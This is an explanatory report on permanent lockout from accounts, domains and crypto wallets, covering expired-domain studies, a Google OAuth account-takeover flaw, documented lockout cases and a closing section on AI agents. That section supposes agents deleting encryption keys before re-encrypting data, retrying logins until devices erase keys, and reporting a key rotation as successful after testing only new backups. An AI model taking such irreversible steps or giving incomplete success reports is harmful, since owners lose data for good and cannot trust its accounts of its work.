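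Far fewer than 65,000 people a day lost a domain against their will, though nobody knows how many fewer. Many previous holders had closed a business or finished a project. Spammers register names in bulk and abandon them instead of paying for renewal. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the names re-registered in summer 2025 had first appeared in 2023 or later, which suggests that many were short-lived from the start.

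Most re-registrations aren't known to be malicious. Infoblox tried to work out what happened to the roughly 50,000 generic names a day and couldn't. A name held for resale can look much like one with ordinary hosting, and privacy services hide the registrant's identity. Buyers include investors, businesses that like the name, and security researchers who want to keep it from criminals.

Muzammil and colleagues give the best available figure for the share of re-registrations that are malicious. They followed re-registrations for 32 days in July and August 2025 and checked which names Infoblox's customers, mostly large organisations, still looked up. To identify malicious domains, they used Infoblox's existing list and a classifier that judged each remaining website by its code, a screenshot and a language model's assessment.

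| Group | Domains | Share of all re-registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Re-registered during the 32 days | 1.5 million | 100% |
| Looked up by at least one customer | 66,000 | About 4% |
| Looked up and malicious | 9,171 | About 0.6% |

Of the re-registered names that Infoblox customers looked up, 13.9% were malicious. Across all re-registered names, the share was at least 0.6%. It could be higher because Muzammil and colleagues didn't examine the 1.4 million names that customers didn't look up, some of which may have been used to attack home users or people in regions where Infoblox has few customers.

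"Malicious" is also a broad category. Of the 3,841 names that the classifier added to Infoblox's list, 3,039 led to gambling sites, 312 to adult content and 308 to scams. A golf club's domain from 1998, for example, now offers a modified gambling app that could contain malware. Such sites can harm visitors, but few seem meant to impersonate the previous holder or get into their accounts.

Infoblox has a commercial interest in making expired domains look dangerous, and two of the four people who wrote *Echoes of the Past* work there. The daily counts of re-registrations are still plausible, because the two studies roughly agree (50,400 from Infoblox and about 46,600 in 2025 from *Echoes of the Past*) and independent figures fit. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* counts nearly 85 million new generic registrations in 2025, or 233,000 a day, and 50,400 is 22% of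 that. *Echoes of the Past* puts re-registrations at only 1% of the 144.6 million registrations it observed in a month. But if Interisle is right, most of those registrations can't have been new, so the 1% isn't comparable with Infoblox's 20%.

Interisle also found that blocklists had added 10% of all new generic names from 2025 by the following May. Names that nobody had used before are often malicious too, so the 13.9% figure doesn't prove that used names are especially dangerous. An expired name can cause a different kind of harm because its visitors and correspondents already trust it. Some criminals appear willing to pay for that trust. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, Infoblox estimates by extrapolation that one group with over 10,000 domains spent more than $7 million on expired names.

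### What researchers received at expired domains

The largest experiment in which researchers bought expired names themselves took place in 2019, when So, Miramirkhani and colleagues registered 201 names for $1,464.64, or about $7 each (*Domains Do Change Their Spots*, 2022). To learn what an attacker with little money could get, they chose names that drop-catchers had passed over but that computers had looked up often before expiry, usually more than a million times.

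They connected each domain to its own server, which hosted a web page and several imitation login services. Each server recorded who contacted it. In four months, the servers received about 651 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses.

Those totals greatly overstate how much people still trusted the names, because automated scanners probe every server on the internet. To identify these scanners, So and colleagues ran 52 control servers with no domain name. Any address that contacted a control server must have found it by scanning, so they classified it as a bot. They also looked for visitors that followed links no human could see, and checked public blocklists, which alone flagged about a third of all addresses.

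The least popular domains received visits from about as many addresses as the control servers did, so perhaps hardly anyone still relied on them. The most popular domains received visits from over ten times as many addresses as the busiest control servers, though they often had no recognisable public website. One had served a widely used Android software library, and another had collected statistics from university computer labs. Others had been used to control malware, or had belonged to a security company that used them to intercept malware traffic. Software kept contacting all of these domains automatically.

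Traffic didn't always decline during the four months, so a former holder can't count on it falling before someone else registers the name. But these were some of the busiest names available, and an average expired domain would receive far less traffic.

In *Expired Domain Dumpster Diving*, DeWeese (2021) monitored five expired domains for six weeks and concluded that a new holder could use the captured data to access the previous owners' accounts and resources. Five selected domains can show that this is possible, but not how often it would work. Cisco Talos, a security research group that collects junk mail through expired domains, reports that it only occasionally receives legitimate messages among the junk, including at domains that once belonged to financial firms.

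*Echoes of the Past* covers many more names because it observed existing traffic and registered none. Here, too, a few names received most of the lookups. About 80% of the newly found malicious domains had roughly a hundred lookups or fewer, but one, netdna-ssl.com, had more than 2.2 million, from 1,121 customer organisations. It had belonged to a content delivery network, a service that stores files for other websites, and many sites were evidently still trying to load files from it. The new holder redirected visitors to a site for downloading social media videos, but could instead have tried to supply harmful code to the sites still requesting files.

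The danger to the previous holder depends more on what still relies on the domain than on how well known the name is. A forgotten domain that only servers used may be more useful to an attacker than the domain of the company's old marketing site.

### Signing in as a failed startup's staff

The new holder of a domain may be able to log in to a former user's account without a password reset if the service accepts "Sign in with Google". In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey (2025) describes buying the domain of one failed startup and re-creating its employees' email accounts with Google. The new accounts contained none of the old mail, but he could use them to log in to the former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom. He also entered HR systems that contained tax documents and social security numbers.

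When someone uses the sign-in button, Google sends the service several pieces of information about them, called claims. Three are relevant here:

| Claim | What it contains | After a stranger re-creates the account |
|---|---|---|
| email | The user's email address | The same |
| hd | The organisation's domain | The same |
| sub | An identifier for the individual Google account | Different |

The services that Ayrey entered identified users by email address, domain, or both, so he looked like the returning employee. Some services also let anyone with an email address at the company's domain join its workspace and see the member list. A new owner of the domain could use that list to re-create more email accounts, which might give access to further services.

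Ayrey estimated that more than 10 million accounts were at risk. He found over 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale and assumed that each startup had had 10 employees who used 10 online services each:

$$100{,}000 \times 10 \times 10 = 10 \text{ million}$$

Only the number of domains comes from data. The calculation also assumes that every service still has the accounts and relies on the vulnerable claims, which Ayrey had tested with one domain. The problem is real, but the figure is only a rough illustration of its possible scale.

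Ayrey reported the problem to Google in September 2024, and two days later Google declined to fix it. Google reopened the case that December, shortly after a security conference accepted his talk, and paid him $1,337. Ayrey understood that a fix was coming, but Google told SecurityWeek (*Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*) that none was necessary because services should identify users by the sub claim. It also blamed startups for failing to delete their accounts with other companies when they closed. Google changed its documentation to warn developers against using the email address as a unique identifier. It still tells them to identify users only by sub, which its developer reference describes as never reused or changed.

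Ayrey argued that services can't rely on sub in practice. An engineer at a large technology company had told him that the identifier changed in about 0.04% of logins, which affected hundreds of users in one week. Google replied that it had no evidence of such changes. Neither side published data to settle the question. Some changes might have an innocent cause, such as a company deleting an employee's Google account and later recreating it.

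If the engineer's figure is right, a service that strictly checks sub would turn away one login in 2,500, and some of those users could lose their accounts for good. A service that ignores sub would let those users in, but it would also admit anyone who buys the domain. Services would do better to treat a changed sub as a warning and ask for another proof of identity. Google's advice is still sound, because a service can help a wrongly rejected user later but can't take back documents that a stranger has downloaded.

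Former employees, who never controlled the domain and can't renew it, are often the most exposed. Ayrey notes that they can no longer protect the data in their old work accounts after leaving a startup. A startup that is closing can protect them by deleting its accounts at outside services before it lets the domain expire.

### Links that outlast the domain

Outside systems sometimes continue to recognise a domain's previous holder after the domain has expired. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues call such a connection a "zombie". They measured how often zombies occur in web certificates, the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) and Maven Central, which all use domain names as proof of identity. ENS lets people send cryptocurrency to a name instead of a long wallet address. Maven Central is a public repository of Java software, where the holder of example.com can publish packages under com.example.

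| System | When it checks the domain | When the old link ends | Share that were zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates (new domains only) | At issue | On expiry, typically after 90 days | 2.7% |
| ENS, link stored on the blockchain | Once | Only if a new holder replaces it | 24% |
| ENS, link stored in DNS | At every use | Usually within minutes | None |
| Maven Central | Once | Never | 15% |

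The results depend mostly on when each system checks the domain. None of the zombies stored on the ENS blockchain had been replaced, so payments to those names still go to the previous holder's wallet. At Maven Central, the median zombie was 3.5 years old. The true shares for Maven Central and the ENS blockchain are probably higher, because public data don't show when a domain changes hands without a new registration. For web certificates as a whole, the share is probably lower than 2.7%, because new domains are more likely than others to be short-lived.

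A one-time check of domain ownership helps people who lose a domain by accident. A Java developer whose domain lapses can keep publishing updates, and someone with an old ENS link still receives payments. But a later buyer of the domain could lose payments to the previous holder's wallet, and people who install the Java packages can't be sure who is publishing them. Checking the domain at every use removes these risks but almost immediately cuts off anyone who lets the domain lapse.

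Certificates pose the same risk on a smaller scale. Of the 675,000 zombie certificates, about 7,300 were still in use on a server after someone else had registered the domain, for a median of 49 days. The domain's previous holder could use such a certificate to impersonate the new holder. Certificate authorities revoked only 4.3% of zombie certificates early, so shorter validity periods protect more effectively than revocation. The industry has agreed to limit validity to 47 days from 2029.

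### How package registries respond

Developers install other people's code from package registries, often automatically, so an attacker who takes over one developer's account could reach everyone who installs that developer's packages.

An early study, *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021), took maintainers' email addresses from the public description files of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and checked whether the domains had expired. It found 2,818 maintainers whose email domains had expired and reported them to npm's security team. Some were probably safe because they had a second login factor or used a different address for the account itself.

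Maven Central relies on human review when someone new claims an existing namespace. Its operator, Sonatype, also said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts associated with expired domains. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found gaps in that protection. Of the 4,053 zombie namespaces they could date, 547 had published new versions after the domain lapsed, and 214 had done so after someone registered the domain again. Some of these versions were published as recently as 2026. The researchers couldn't tell who had published them. Many may come from the original developers, who keep their publishing rights after the domain lapses, so the 214 cases can't all be assumed to be attacks.

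PyPI, the Python registry, does not send password resets to addresses whose domains have entered the redemption period. It gets each domain's status from Domainr, a service that tracks domain registrations, and updates its records daily. It chose a 30-day interval for its queries because an expiring domain usually spends at least that long in the grace or redemption period.

By August 2025, PyPI had stopped trusting more than 1,800 email addresses. About 1,500 came from the initial backlog, leaving a little over 300 from roughly the next ten weeks, or about four a day. At that rate, the total would be around 3,400 by October 2026, though this is an extrapolation, not a PyPI figure.

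The defence mainly protects older accounts. PyPI has required a second login factor for any account active since the start of 2024, so a new domain holder who received a reset link would still need that factor or have to go through full account recovery. During recovery, PyPI may ask for proof through the account owner's other online accounts. The new holder might be able to provide it if those accounts use the same expired domain.

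PyPI acknowledges that it can't detect a domain that changes hands without expiring, and it assumes that both parties to such a transfer are cooperating. That assumption can fail when a registrar sells an expired domain before deleting it. Because the domain never enters redemption, PyPI would probably treat the sale as an ordinary transfer and keep trusting email addresses at the domain, even though the previous holder never agreed to that specific sale. Some country-code domains have no redemption period. PyPI's checks also came too late for domains that strangers had registered before 2025, which would look like any other active domain.

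## Documented cases of lockout and what decided recovery

Individual cases can show why one owner regains access and another doesn't, which counts of dormant coins and expired domains can't. Of the seven cases below, three involve cryptocurrency that has been out of reach for years, and three involve accounts that their owners regained within about two weeks. The seventh involves a wallet that its owner opened after eleven years with help from an AI system. No AI agent caused any of the losses.

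### A password on a lost piece of paper

In 2011, the programmer Stefan Thomas received 7,002 bitcoins for making an educational video about the currency. He stored the private keys on an IronKey, an encrypted USB drive, and lost the paper with its password the same year, according to Blockworks' *Crypto security firm offers to recover ex-Ripple CTO's bitcoin fortune*. The drive allows ten wrong guesses before its contents become permanently unreadable. When the *New York Times* reported his case in January 2021, he had two guesses left.

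The coins are still in the ledger, and the keys are on the drive. TechRadar's *IronKey maker couldn't liberate this locked $260m Bitcoin wallet* explains that the manufacturer can't help because it designed the drive so that nobody can open it without the password. Unless Thomas remembers the password or finds the paper it was written on, he needs someone who can defeat the drive's protection.

At least one company, the cryptocurrency recovery firm Unciphered, claims it can open Thomas's IronKey drive. Unciphered's *Project* describes how the firm read the *Times* article and decided to take on the IronKey. In October 2023 it published an open letter offering to open the drive, but Blockworks reported that Thomas had not accepted. Unciphered sells recovery services, so it has an interest in making the claim. Thomas also has good reason to be careful, since a failed attack could destroy the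 only copy of his keys. He loses little by waiting as long as the drive still works, though it is now about fifteen years old.

Thomas was still locked out in early 2026, according to Live Bitcoin News (2026). ThreatCluster's *Stefan Thomas Faces Final Password Attempts for $777 Million Bitcoin Fortune* (2026), published that July, reports that he has hired the forensics firm Naxo and the security researcher Chris Tarnovsky, so far without success. But $777 million implies a price of about $111,000 per bitcoin, and bitcoin traded at about $80,000 in May 2026. The item may therefore repeat an older report, so it is weak evidence of events that summer.

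### A disk in a landfill

James Howells mined 8,000 bitcoins in 2009 and kept the private key on a hard drive. In 2013 his partner threw the drive away by mistake during a clear-out, and it ended up in the Docksway landfill in Newport, Wales, according to Hausfeld's *Waste not, want not* (2025). Unlike Thomas, who has his drive but lacks the password, Howells would have to find his drive, and it would have to still be readable.

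Newport City Council, which runs the landfill, repeatedly refused to let Howells dig for the hard drive. He sued, and on 9 January 2025 the High Court dismissed the claim without a trial. The judge found no reasonable grounds for bringing the case and no realistic prospect of success (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court dismisses claim against council over hard drive*, 2025). The council had become the owner of the drive and lawfully controlled access to it, according to barrister James Goudie's note on the judgment (Goudie, 2025).

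Even if Howells had won, he would have gained only the chance to search. The waste company Business Waste put his odds of finding the drive at about one in 902 million, according to Protos' *Bitcoin landfill guy loses UK appeal, plans human rights case*. That figure looks like the odds of picking out the drive at random. A systematic excavation should have much better odds, because it would go through all the waste in the likeliest area. The condition of the disk after more than a decade underground is probably the bigger unknown.

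In March 2025, a Court of Appeal judge refused Howells permission to appeal. Howells said he would go to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Man behind legal challenge over bitcoin wallet*. Protos reported that the council planned to close the landfill by 2026 and turn it into a solar farm, which would make a search even harder.

### Working keys to wallets that no longer worked

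The owners in the Parity case still had their keys. Parity, a software company, offered wallets on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs called smart contracts. Each wallet was a smart contract that released funds only when enough of its owners had signed. Parity put most of the wallet code in one shared contract, the library, to avoid repeating it in every wallet. OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts, describes the wallets as very thin contracts that passed nearly every instruction to the library.

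The library was also a contract that someone could own, and Parity had never claimed it. On 6 November 2017, a user called devops199 destroyed it in two steps:

1. The user called initWallet, the function that sets up a new wallet, on the library itself. Since nobody had done this before, the user became the library's owner.
2. As owner, the user called kill, which removed the library from the blockchain.

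Every wallet still had the library's address written into its code, but that address no longer held any code. According to Condon's *Postmortem*, the wallets had therefore lost the logic they needed to send funds, and their owners could not direct them to a replacement. The user had apparently mistaken the library for an ordinary wallet.

In a report quoted by Sophos, Parity counted 587 blocked wallets containing 513,774.16 ether, Ethereum's currency. The ether was worth roughly $150 million at the time, and over 300,000 of it belonged to a single organisation, the Web3 Foundation. The code that OpenZeppelin published shows that a wallet could accept deposits without the library, so someone who hadn't heard the news could keep sending ether that nobody could withdraw.

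Parity could have prevented the lockout by calling one function to initialise the library. A GitHub user had pointed out the problem in August and recommended doing this, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity interpreted the recommendation as an improvement and planned to include it in a later routine update.

The ledger shows who owns the wallets, the owners can still sign transactions, and the library's code is public. But only a change to Ethereum's rules could restore working code, which the people who run its software would have to adopt together. Developers drafted proposals, EIP-156 and EIP-999, that would have released the funds, but the community could not agree and the ether stayed frozen.

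Supporters of a rescue argue that it would return money to known owners without taking it from anyone. Opponents argue that a ledger is less dependable for everyone else if its users can vote to reverse one costly mistake, and that those with the most money at stake would get the most help. Ethereum's users also knew that such a vote could split the network. This had happened in 2016, when they changed the ledger to undo a theft from an investment fund called The DAO and some users refused to accept the change.

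### An old file that opened a wallet

In May 2026, an X user called cprkrn announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had "cracked" a bitcoin wallet he had been locked out of for eleven years. About 5 bitcoins, worth about $400,000, left the wallet that day (Chmiel, 2026, *This Bitcoiner Claims Claude AI Helped Recover 5 BTC Dormant Since 2015*).

He had bought the coins in 2015 for about $250 each and kept them in a Blockchain.com wallet. He then changed the password while stoned and forgot it. He remembered two of its three parts and used a program to try about 3.5 trillion combinations on rented graphics processors, but none worked (Gizmodo, 2026).

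A few weeks before the recovery, he found a mnemonic, a list of words he had written down as a backup. It stood for his previous password, according to TechSpot, but that password no longer opened the current wallet. Some reports call the mnemonic a seed phrase, but a seed phrase would have rebuilt the keys by itself. He then uploaded the contents of his old college computer to Claude, which found an older copy of the wallet file containing the private keys.

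Changing a wallet's password normally re-encrypts only the current copy, so an earlier backup still opens with the earlier password. The private keys stay the same because the ledger ties the coins to them, so the owner could spend the coins using the keys in the old backup, without the password he had been trying to guess.

No one has shown that any encryption was broken. Recovery experts told Chmiel that the work was file forensics, not cryptographic cracking. The ledger shows that someone with the keys moved the coins, but the account of how the owner got the keys comes from the owner himself, who is pseudonymous. TechSpot dates the wallet file to December 2019, which doesn't quite fit, because he is supposed to have changed the password more than four years earlier. Perhaps he copied the file to that computer in 2019.

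Claude's contribution was still useful because a person may not recognise an old wallet file among thousands, or realise that it goes with a password they had given up on. But an owner who uploads an entire computer may also upload the private keys, creating another copy of them. Moving the coins to a new wallet straight away, as this owner apparently did, makes the old keys worthless to anyone who finds them later.

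### One blank field

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, ran many of its systems in a private cloud, a group of virtual servers that Google hosted for it alone. When Google's staff set it up with an internal tool in early 2023, they left one field blank, so the tool set a fixed one-year term (Google Cloud, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers*, 2024). When the year ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud. UniSuper got no warning, because Google sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested.

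UniSuper lost access on 2 May 2024 and completed its restoration on 15 May, according to TechSpot. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reports that the fund lost both its primary and secondary infrastructure. Duplicate systems protect against a broken machine or a fire in one building, but the deletion removed the duplicates too.

Accounts differ on which backups survived. TechSpot reported that UniSuper also lost its backups at Google and had to recover from third-party ones. Google Cloud says that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, were unharmed and helped the recovery "along with third party backup software". Google knows its own systems best, but it has an interest in showing that its storage survived. Using third-party software doesn't necessarily mean that UniSuper stored a copy with another company. By Google's account, UniSuper recovered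 because it had backups outside the deleted private cloud, some of which were still at Google.

The confusion began with an early joint statement, which attributed the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud subscription to an "inadvertent misconfiguration" without making clear who had made the mistake or how much had been deleted. In *What went wrong with UniSuper and Google Cloud?*, Compton criticises Google for letting millions of people believe it had deleted a company's entire cloud environment. Google later specified that it had deleted only one of UniSuper's several private clouds. Compton concludes that the fault was entirely Google's.

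Google has since retired the tool, checked its other private clouds for the same problem and corrected the deletion process. It also says it normally protects customers with recoverable deletion, advance notice and human review. None of these prevented the loss, because the deletion, which nobody had requested, bypassed the notice that would have alerted UniSuper.

### Two weeks without an AWS account

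Abdelkader Boudih, a programmer in Morocco who maintains widely used packages for the Ruby language, lost access to a ten-year-old AWS account in July 2025. He writes under the name Seuros. The main source for what happened is his own timeline, in Seuros (2025), in *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning*:

| Date in 2025 | What happened, according to Boudih |
|---|---|
| 10 July | AWS asks him to verify the account within five days |
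| 14 July | He contacts support because the form has expired |
| 20 July | AWS sends a new form |
| 21–22 July | He submits his ID and a utility bill, and AWS calls the document unreadable |
| 23 July | AWS terminates the account |
| 29 July | Support tells him that AWS terminated his resources because he missed the deadline |
| 2 August | He publishes his complaint |
| 4 August | Tarus Balog, an AWS employee who works with open-source communities, contacts him |
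| 6 August | AWS restores the account |

Boudih writes in *AWS Restored My Account* (Seuros) that he found his servers had only been stopped. AWS uses "stopped" for a server that is switched off but keeps its disk, and "terminated" for one that no longer exists. AWS had terminated his database but still had a backup of it from 19 July, four days after the date it had given for the termination. Boudih considers it possible that support was wrong about what remained, or that AWS had a way to restore terminated resources that it doesn't offer to customers.

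Before the restoration, an AWS spokesperson told reporters that the company had warned the user in advance and had suspended his account under its standard security procedure for failed verification. *AWS Data Crisis* (Hunt, 2025) reports that the spokesperson also denied that the suspension was an error or an accident. But Tom's Hardware's *AWS user’s data returned* points out that AWS didn't explain why the account was apparently terminated so soon afterwards.

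Balog later gave Boudih a fuller explanation. Someone else had been paying his bill, about $200 a month, which linked his resources to the payer's account. When the payer stopped paying, AWS's action against the payer also affected Boudih's resources. AWS had to restore both accounts before it could separate them, and then Boudih needed only one command to remove the link. An anonymous person who claimed to work at AWS had told him instead that a colleague had turned a test run into a real deletion by mistyping an option. Boudih says he can't prove this, and the payer link explains the case without it.

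The loss also affected people who had no account with AWS. Boudih kept backups for a call centre with 60 remote workers. When water destroyed its server room, he couldn't restore its systems because the encryption keys were on one of his AWS servers. He had replicated his data across several AWS regions and stored his keys separately, but AWS controlled access to all of it. Even after the restoration, he was missing his last few weeks of work because some keys hadn't synchronised.

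Balog had not expected to succeed, and in *Amazon Web Services* (2026), on his blog Adventures in OSS, he recalls thinking that if the data was gone, it was gone. He credits the support team with the restoration and says he only "poke[d] the right bear". AWS began an internal review, but Boudih writes in *AWS Fired the One Employee Who Gave a Damn* (Seuros, 2026) that the company has not said publicly whether it fixed the problem with linked payers. AWS dismissed Balog in May 2026, though Boudih doesn't claim that the dismissal was connected to his case.

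### A gift card and an Apple account

Paris Buttfield-Addison, an author of programming books, tried to redeem a $500 Apple gift card in December 2025 to pay for online storage. The code failed, and soon afterwards Apple locked the account he had used for about 25 years. His post, Paris (2025), lists what he lost access to, including terabytes of family photos, his messages and his purchases. Some of his devices still partly worked, but others had become useless.

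Apple's support staff would not tell him why his account had been disabled. They said escalating the case wouldn't change the outcome and advised him to open a new account. He feared that Apple would connect a new account to the banned one and disable it too, and that he might lose his developer membership for trying to get around the ban. He also couldn't send documents to support through Apple's system, because it required a working Apple account.

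Buttfield-Addison published his complaint on 13 December. Apple's Executive Relations team, which deals with serious complaints, contacted him the next day, and on 18 December he reported that the account was working again. A representative from the team told him that someone had already redeemed the card and that this had affected his account. He took this to mean that a thief had tampered with the card before he bought it.

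That explanation reached the public only through him. According to Tsai's running record, *Locked Out of Apple Account Due to Gift Card* (2025), an unnamed Apple support adviser told the news site AppleInsider that the card was very unlikely to have caused the lock by itself. Tsai, a Mac software developer, replies that people always say this, but he can't recall a case where the locked-out customer turned out to have done anything wrong. Without a public account from Apple, we can't tell what else, if anything, counted against Buttfield-Addison.

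He had backups of most of his data, including the photos, but not of documents he was editing with others, and no backup could restore his purchases. Tsai adds that if iCloud isn't working, even a full restoration of a Mac can't bring back its passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites. The owner could therefore also be locked out of accounts at other companies.

### The three questions applied

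| Case | Does the information exist? | Who could restore access? | Deadline or new holder? | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Yes, but encrypted on the drive | Nobody by authority; perhaps a specialist who can defeat the drive | No deadline, but only two guesses left | Still locked out in early 2026 |
| Howells | Only if the disk is still readable | Nobody can replace the key; the council controls the search | The council owns the disk and plans to close the site | Lost in court; refused permission to appeal in March 2025 |
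| Parity | Yes | Ethereum's users, by changing its rules | Neither | Funds still frozen |
| cprkrn | Yes, in an old wallet file | The owner, with an old password | Neither | Recovered in May 2026 |
| UniSuper | Yes, in backups | UniSuper and Google | The term had already ended | Restored by 15 May 2024 |
| Boudih | Yes, nearly all of it | AWS staff with enough authority | AWS gave no clear date | Restored on 6 August 2025 |
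| Buttfield-Addison | Yes, at Apple | Apple's Executive Relations team | None that he knew of | Restored on 18 December 2025 |

In all four recoveries, the information still existed. It also still existed for Thomas and the Parity owners, so a surviving copy was necessary but not enough, because somebody has to be able to use it. Nobody has the password to Thomas's copy, while the owner of the Blockchain.com wallet found a copy that matched a password he had.

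For UniSuper and the wallet owner, recovery depended on a usable copy. Boudih and Buttfield-Addison needed someone with the authority to overrule an earlier decision. A copy may not be enough to recover an account. Buttfield-Addison's backups preserved his photos, but only Apple could let him use his purchases and sign in again.

People with the authority to help did not always have a reason to use it. Newport's council could have allowed a search, and Ethereum's users could have changed their rules, but either rescue would have imposed costs or risks on people who had lost nothing. AWS and Apple faced no such conflict in helping their customers, and refusing had become embarrassing. Publicity was probably not the only factor. Boudih insists that one employee who cared made the difference, but that employee had learned of the case from his blog post, so publicity at least brought it to the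 attention of someone who could act on it.

The evidence that backups with an independent provider decide recovery is weaker than the usual advice to keep them suggests. UniSuper is the only case in which such a backup may have helped, and whether it did is unclear from Google's description of the incident. The advice is still good, because a full copy with another company would have let Boudih keep working during the dispute, provided that it included his encryption keys. He now keeps several backups with different providers and controls the keys himself.

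A company's refusal is not always final. AWS told Boudih that his resources were gone, and Apple told Buttfield-Addison that escalation was pointless, yet both companies restored the accounts within days of a public complaint. Frontline staff may not know what a more senior team can do, so it makes sense to keep asking companies like these, whereas Thomas would gain nothing by asking the IronKey's maker again.

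### Why these cases became known

Famous losses are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Thomas's bitcoins would have been worth about $560 million at the May 2026 price, while someone who has lost $200 in bitcoin is unlikely to sue a council or attract a recovery firm. Boudih and Buttfield-Addison were both well known among programmers. According to Tsai, Adam Engst of the Apple newsletter TidBITS found over a thousand discussions when he searched Apple's support forum for "gift card disabled". Many of the people posting were probably victims of scams, and most had no large audience or friends inside Apple.

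These cases probably make publicity look more effective than it is, because journalists rarely report on complaints that nobody read. They may also make ordinary support look worse than it is, since an owner who gets an account back after one phone call has little reason to write about it. This bias is stronger for the wallet recovery. A user who regains $400,000 with Claude's help may publicize it, but people who upload the contents of an old laptop and find nothing probably won't, so the odds of recovery can't be estimated from one success.

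## How routine work by AI agents can cause permanent lockout

An AI agent can permanently lock its owner out while working normally and following instructions. This can happen when someone asks it to replace a key, delete old credentials or reduce the cloud bill, and it does two steps in the wrong order. Human administrators make the same mistakes, but an agent can repeat one across hundreds of accounts before anyone checks its work.

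Every such task has a last reversible step, after which nobody can restore access. A safe procedure puts all the checks before that point.

### Rotating a key

Key rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and withdrawing the old one. Suppose the company with the encrypted backups asks an agent to rotate two keys: the access key that its backup program uses to sign in to AWS, and the encryption key that protects the backup files. The safe order is:

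1. Create the new key and store it somewhere permanent.
2. Distribute it to every program that uses the old one.
3. Test it from a second session while the first stays open.
4. Re-encrypt the old data with the new key, or decide to keep the old key.
5. Disable the old key.
6. Wait to see whether anything still needs it.
7. Delete the old key.

An agent that replaces an AWS access key has to store the new key immediately because AWS shows the secret part only once, according to AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys*. The agent can use AWS's logs to find programs that still use the old key. It needs to test the new key in a second session because the first may still be using the old key, so a command could succeed there even if the new key doesn't work. If the test fails, the agent can fix the problem from the first session, which is still open.

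Step 4 applies only to encryption keys, and skipping it does the most damage. Google Cloud's *Rotate a key* explains that rotating a key creates a new version for new data but doesn't re-encrypt existing data, so the old versions stay active to keep that data readable. Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* tells users to decrypt the data with the old version, encrypt it again with the new one, and only then disable or destroy the old version.

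An agent that disables the old key version too early can enable it again. If it destroys that version, older backups become permanently unreadable when the deletion window ends, although new backups will still work. An agent that tests the rotation only by making and opening a new backup would therefore report success. It should also open one of the oldest backups while the old key version is disabled.

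Disabling an access key before deleting it lets an administrator quickly re-enable it if an application stops working, as the AWS Security Blog points out. The length of the wait before deletion should depend on whatever uses the key least often, because a program that runs once a month has only about a 1-in-30 chance of running during a one-day wait.

| If the agent deletes the old key... | What fails | Can the company recover? |
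|---|---|---|
| Before distributing the new one | Programs that still use the old key | Yes, for an access key, by giving them the new one |
| Before testing the new one | Possibly the agent's own access | Yes, if another administrator can sign in |
| Before re-encrypting | Every file that only the old key can open | Only during the deletion window, or from a copy of the key |
| Before the wait is over | Programs that run rarely | Usually for an access key; for an encryption key, only as above |

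AWS allows each user only two access keys. It is safer to create a new key before deleting an old one, but if the user already has two, the agent must delete one first. Deleting the older key could remove the one that works, so the agent should find out which key is still in use, deactivate the other, and wait before deleting it.

### Other routine tasks

The same approach applies to other routine jobs:

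| Task | Safe order | Last reversible step |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "unused" credentials | Check logs, ask the owner, disable, wait, delete | Disabling, or scheduling deletion if there is a window |
| Replace the last administrator | Add the new one, sign in as them, change a setting, remove the old one | Testing the new administrator |
| Replace a second login factor | Register the new factor, save recovery codes, sign in with it, remove the old one | Signing in with the new factor |
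| Close an account to save money | List what depends on it, move that elsewhere, test it, close the account | Closing, while the provider can still reopen it |
| Overwrite a secrets file | Save a copy, write a new file, compare, replace, test | Replacing the file, if the copy survives |
| Create a key in a disposable environment | Create the key, store it outside, restore it elsewhere, start using it | Creating the key, before anything depends on it |
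| Renew a domain | Renew early, check the registrar's account and the payment, archive the warning | Letting the name expire, until the redemption period ends |

An agent can't always tell whether a credential is unused. AWS's key service doesn't record how much data a key has encrypted, so an agent has to infer this from past activity. A key that protects seven-year-old tax records may show no activity. Google Cloud recommends disabling a service account, which programs use to sign in, then waiting at least 24 hours and watching for unintended consequences before deleting it. One day would reveal a program that runs every night but probably not one that prepares annual financial statements. Google can restore a deleted service account within 30 days but not after that, even if the customer contacts support, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts*.

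Removing administrators can cause a lockout even when the platform protects the last one. Microsoft prevents anyone from deleting the last top-level administrator in Entra, its sign-in service for organisations. But if Entra copies accounts from the organisation's own directory, someone can still delete or disable that administrator's account there.

Microsoft also describes a lockout that can happen without deleting any accounts. An organisation can require administrators to activate their powers each time they need them and to get each activation approved. If it names no approvers, the active administrators approve requests. If no administrator is active, nobody can approve the first request. An agent asked to reduce permanent administrator rights could cause this lockout through a few changes that each look like a security improvement.

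Another problem is that agents often can't use second factors. *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, a guide from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), warns that agents tend to treat a failed login as a temporary fault and try again. The laboratory's system responds by blocking the computer's network address for two minutes and doubles the length of each further block, so the tenth would last about 17 hours. The block affects everyone who shares the address, possibly including a colleague who was about to cancel a deletion. On a device that erases its key after ten wrong guesses, retrying could make the loss permanent within seconds.

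An AI agent looking for savings may well suggest closing an AWS account that a company uses only to store backup keys, because the account has little activity and the bill doesn't show that files elsewhere depend on those keys. Closing the account stops the charges for its encryption keys but also makes them inaccessible.

Secrets files, which hold a program's passwords and keys, often lack the version history that protects its code. CSAIL advises keeping secrets out of code repositories, where others might read them, but then nobody can use the repository to undo a bad edit. It also advises hiding these files from agents, which protects the secrets from leaks. But an agent that can write to a file without reading it can't see what it is overwriting, so the owner should block both reading and writing.

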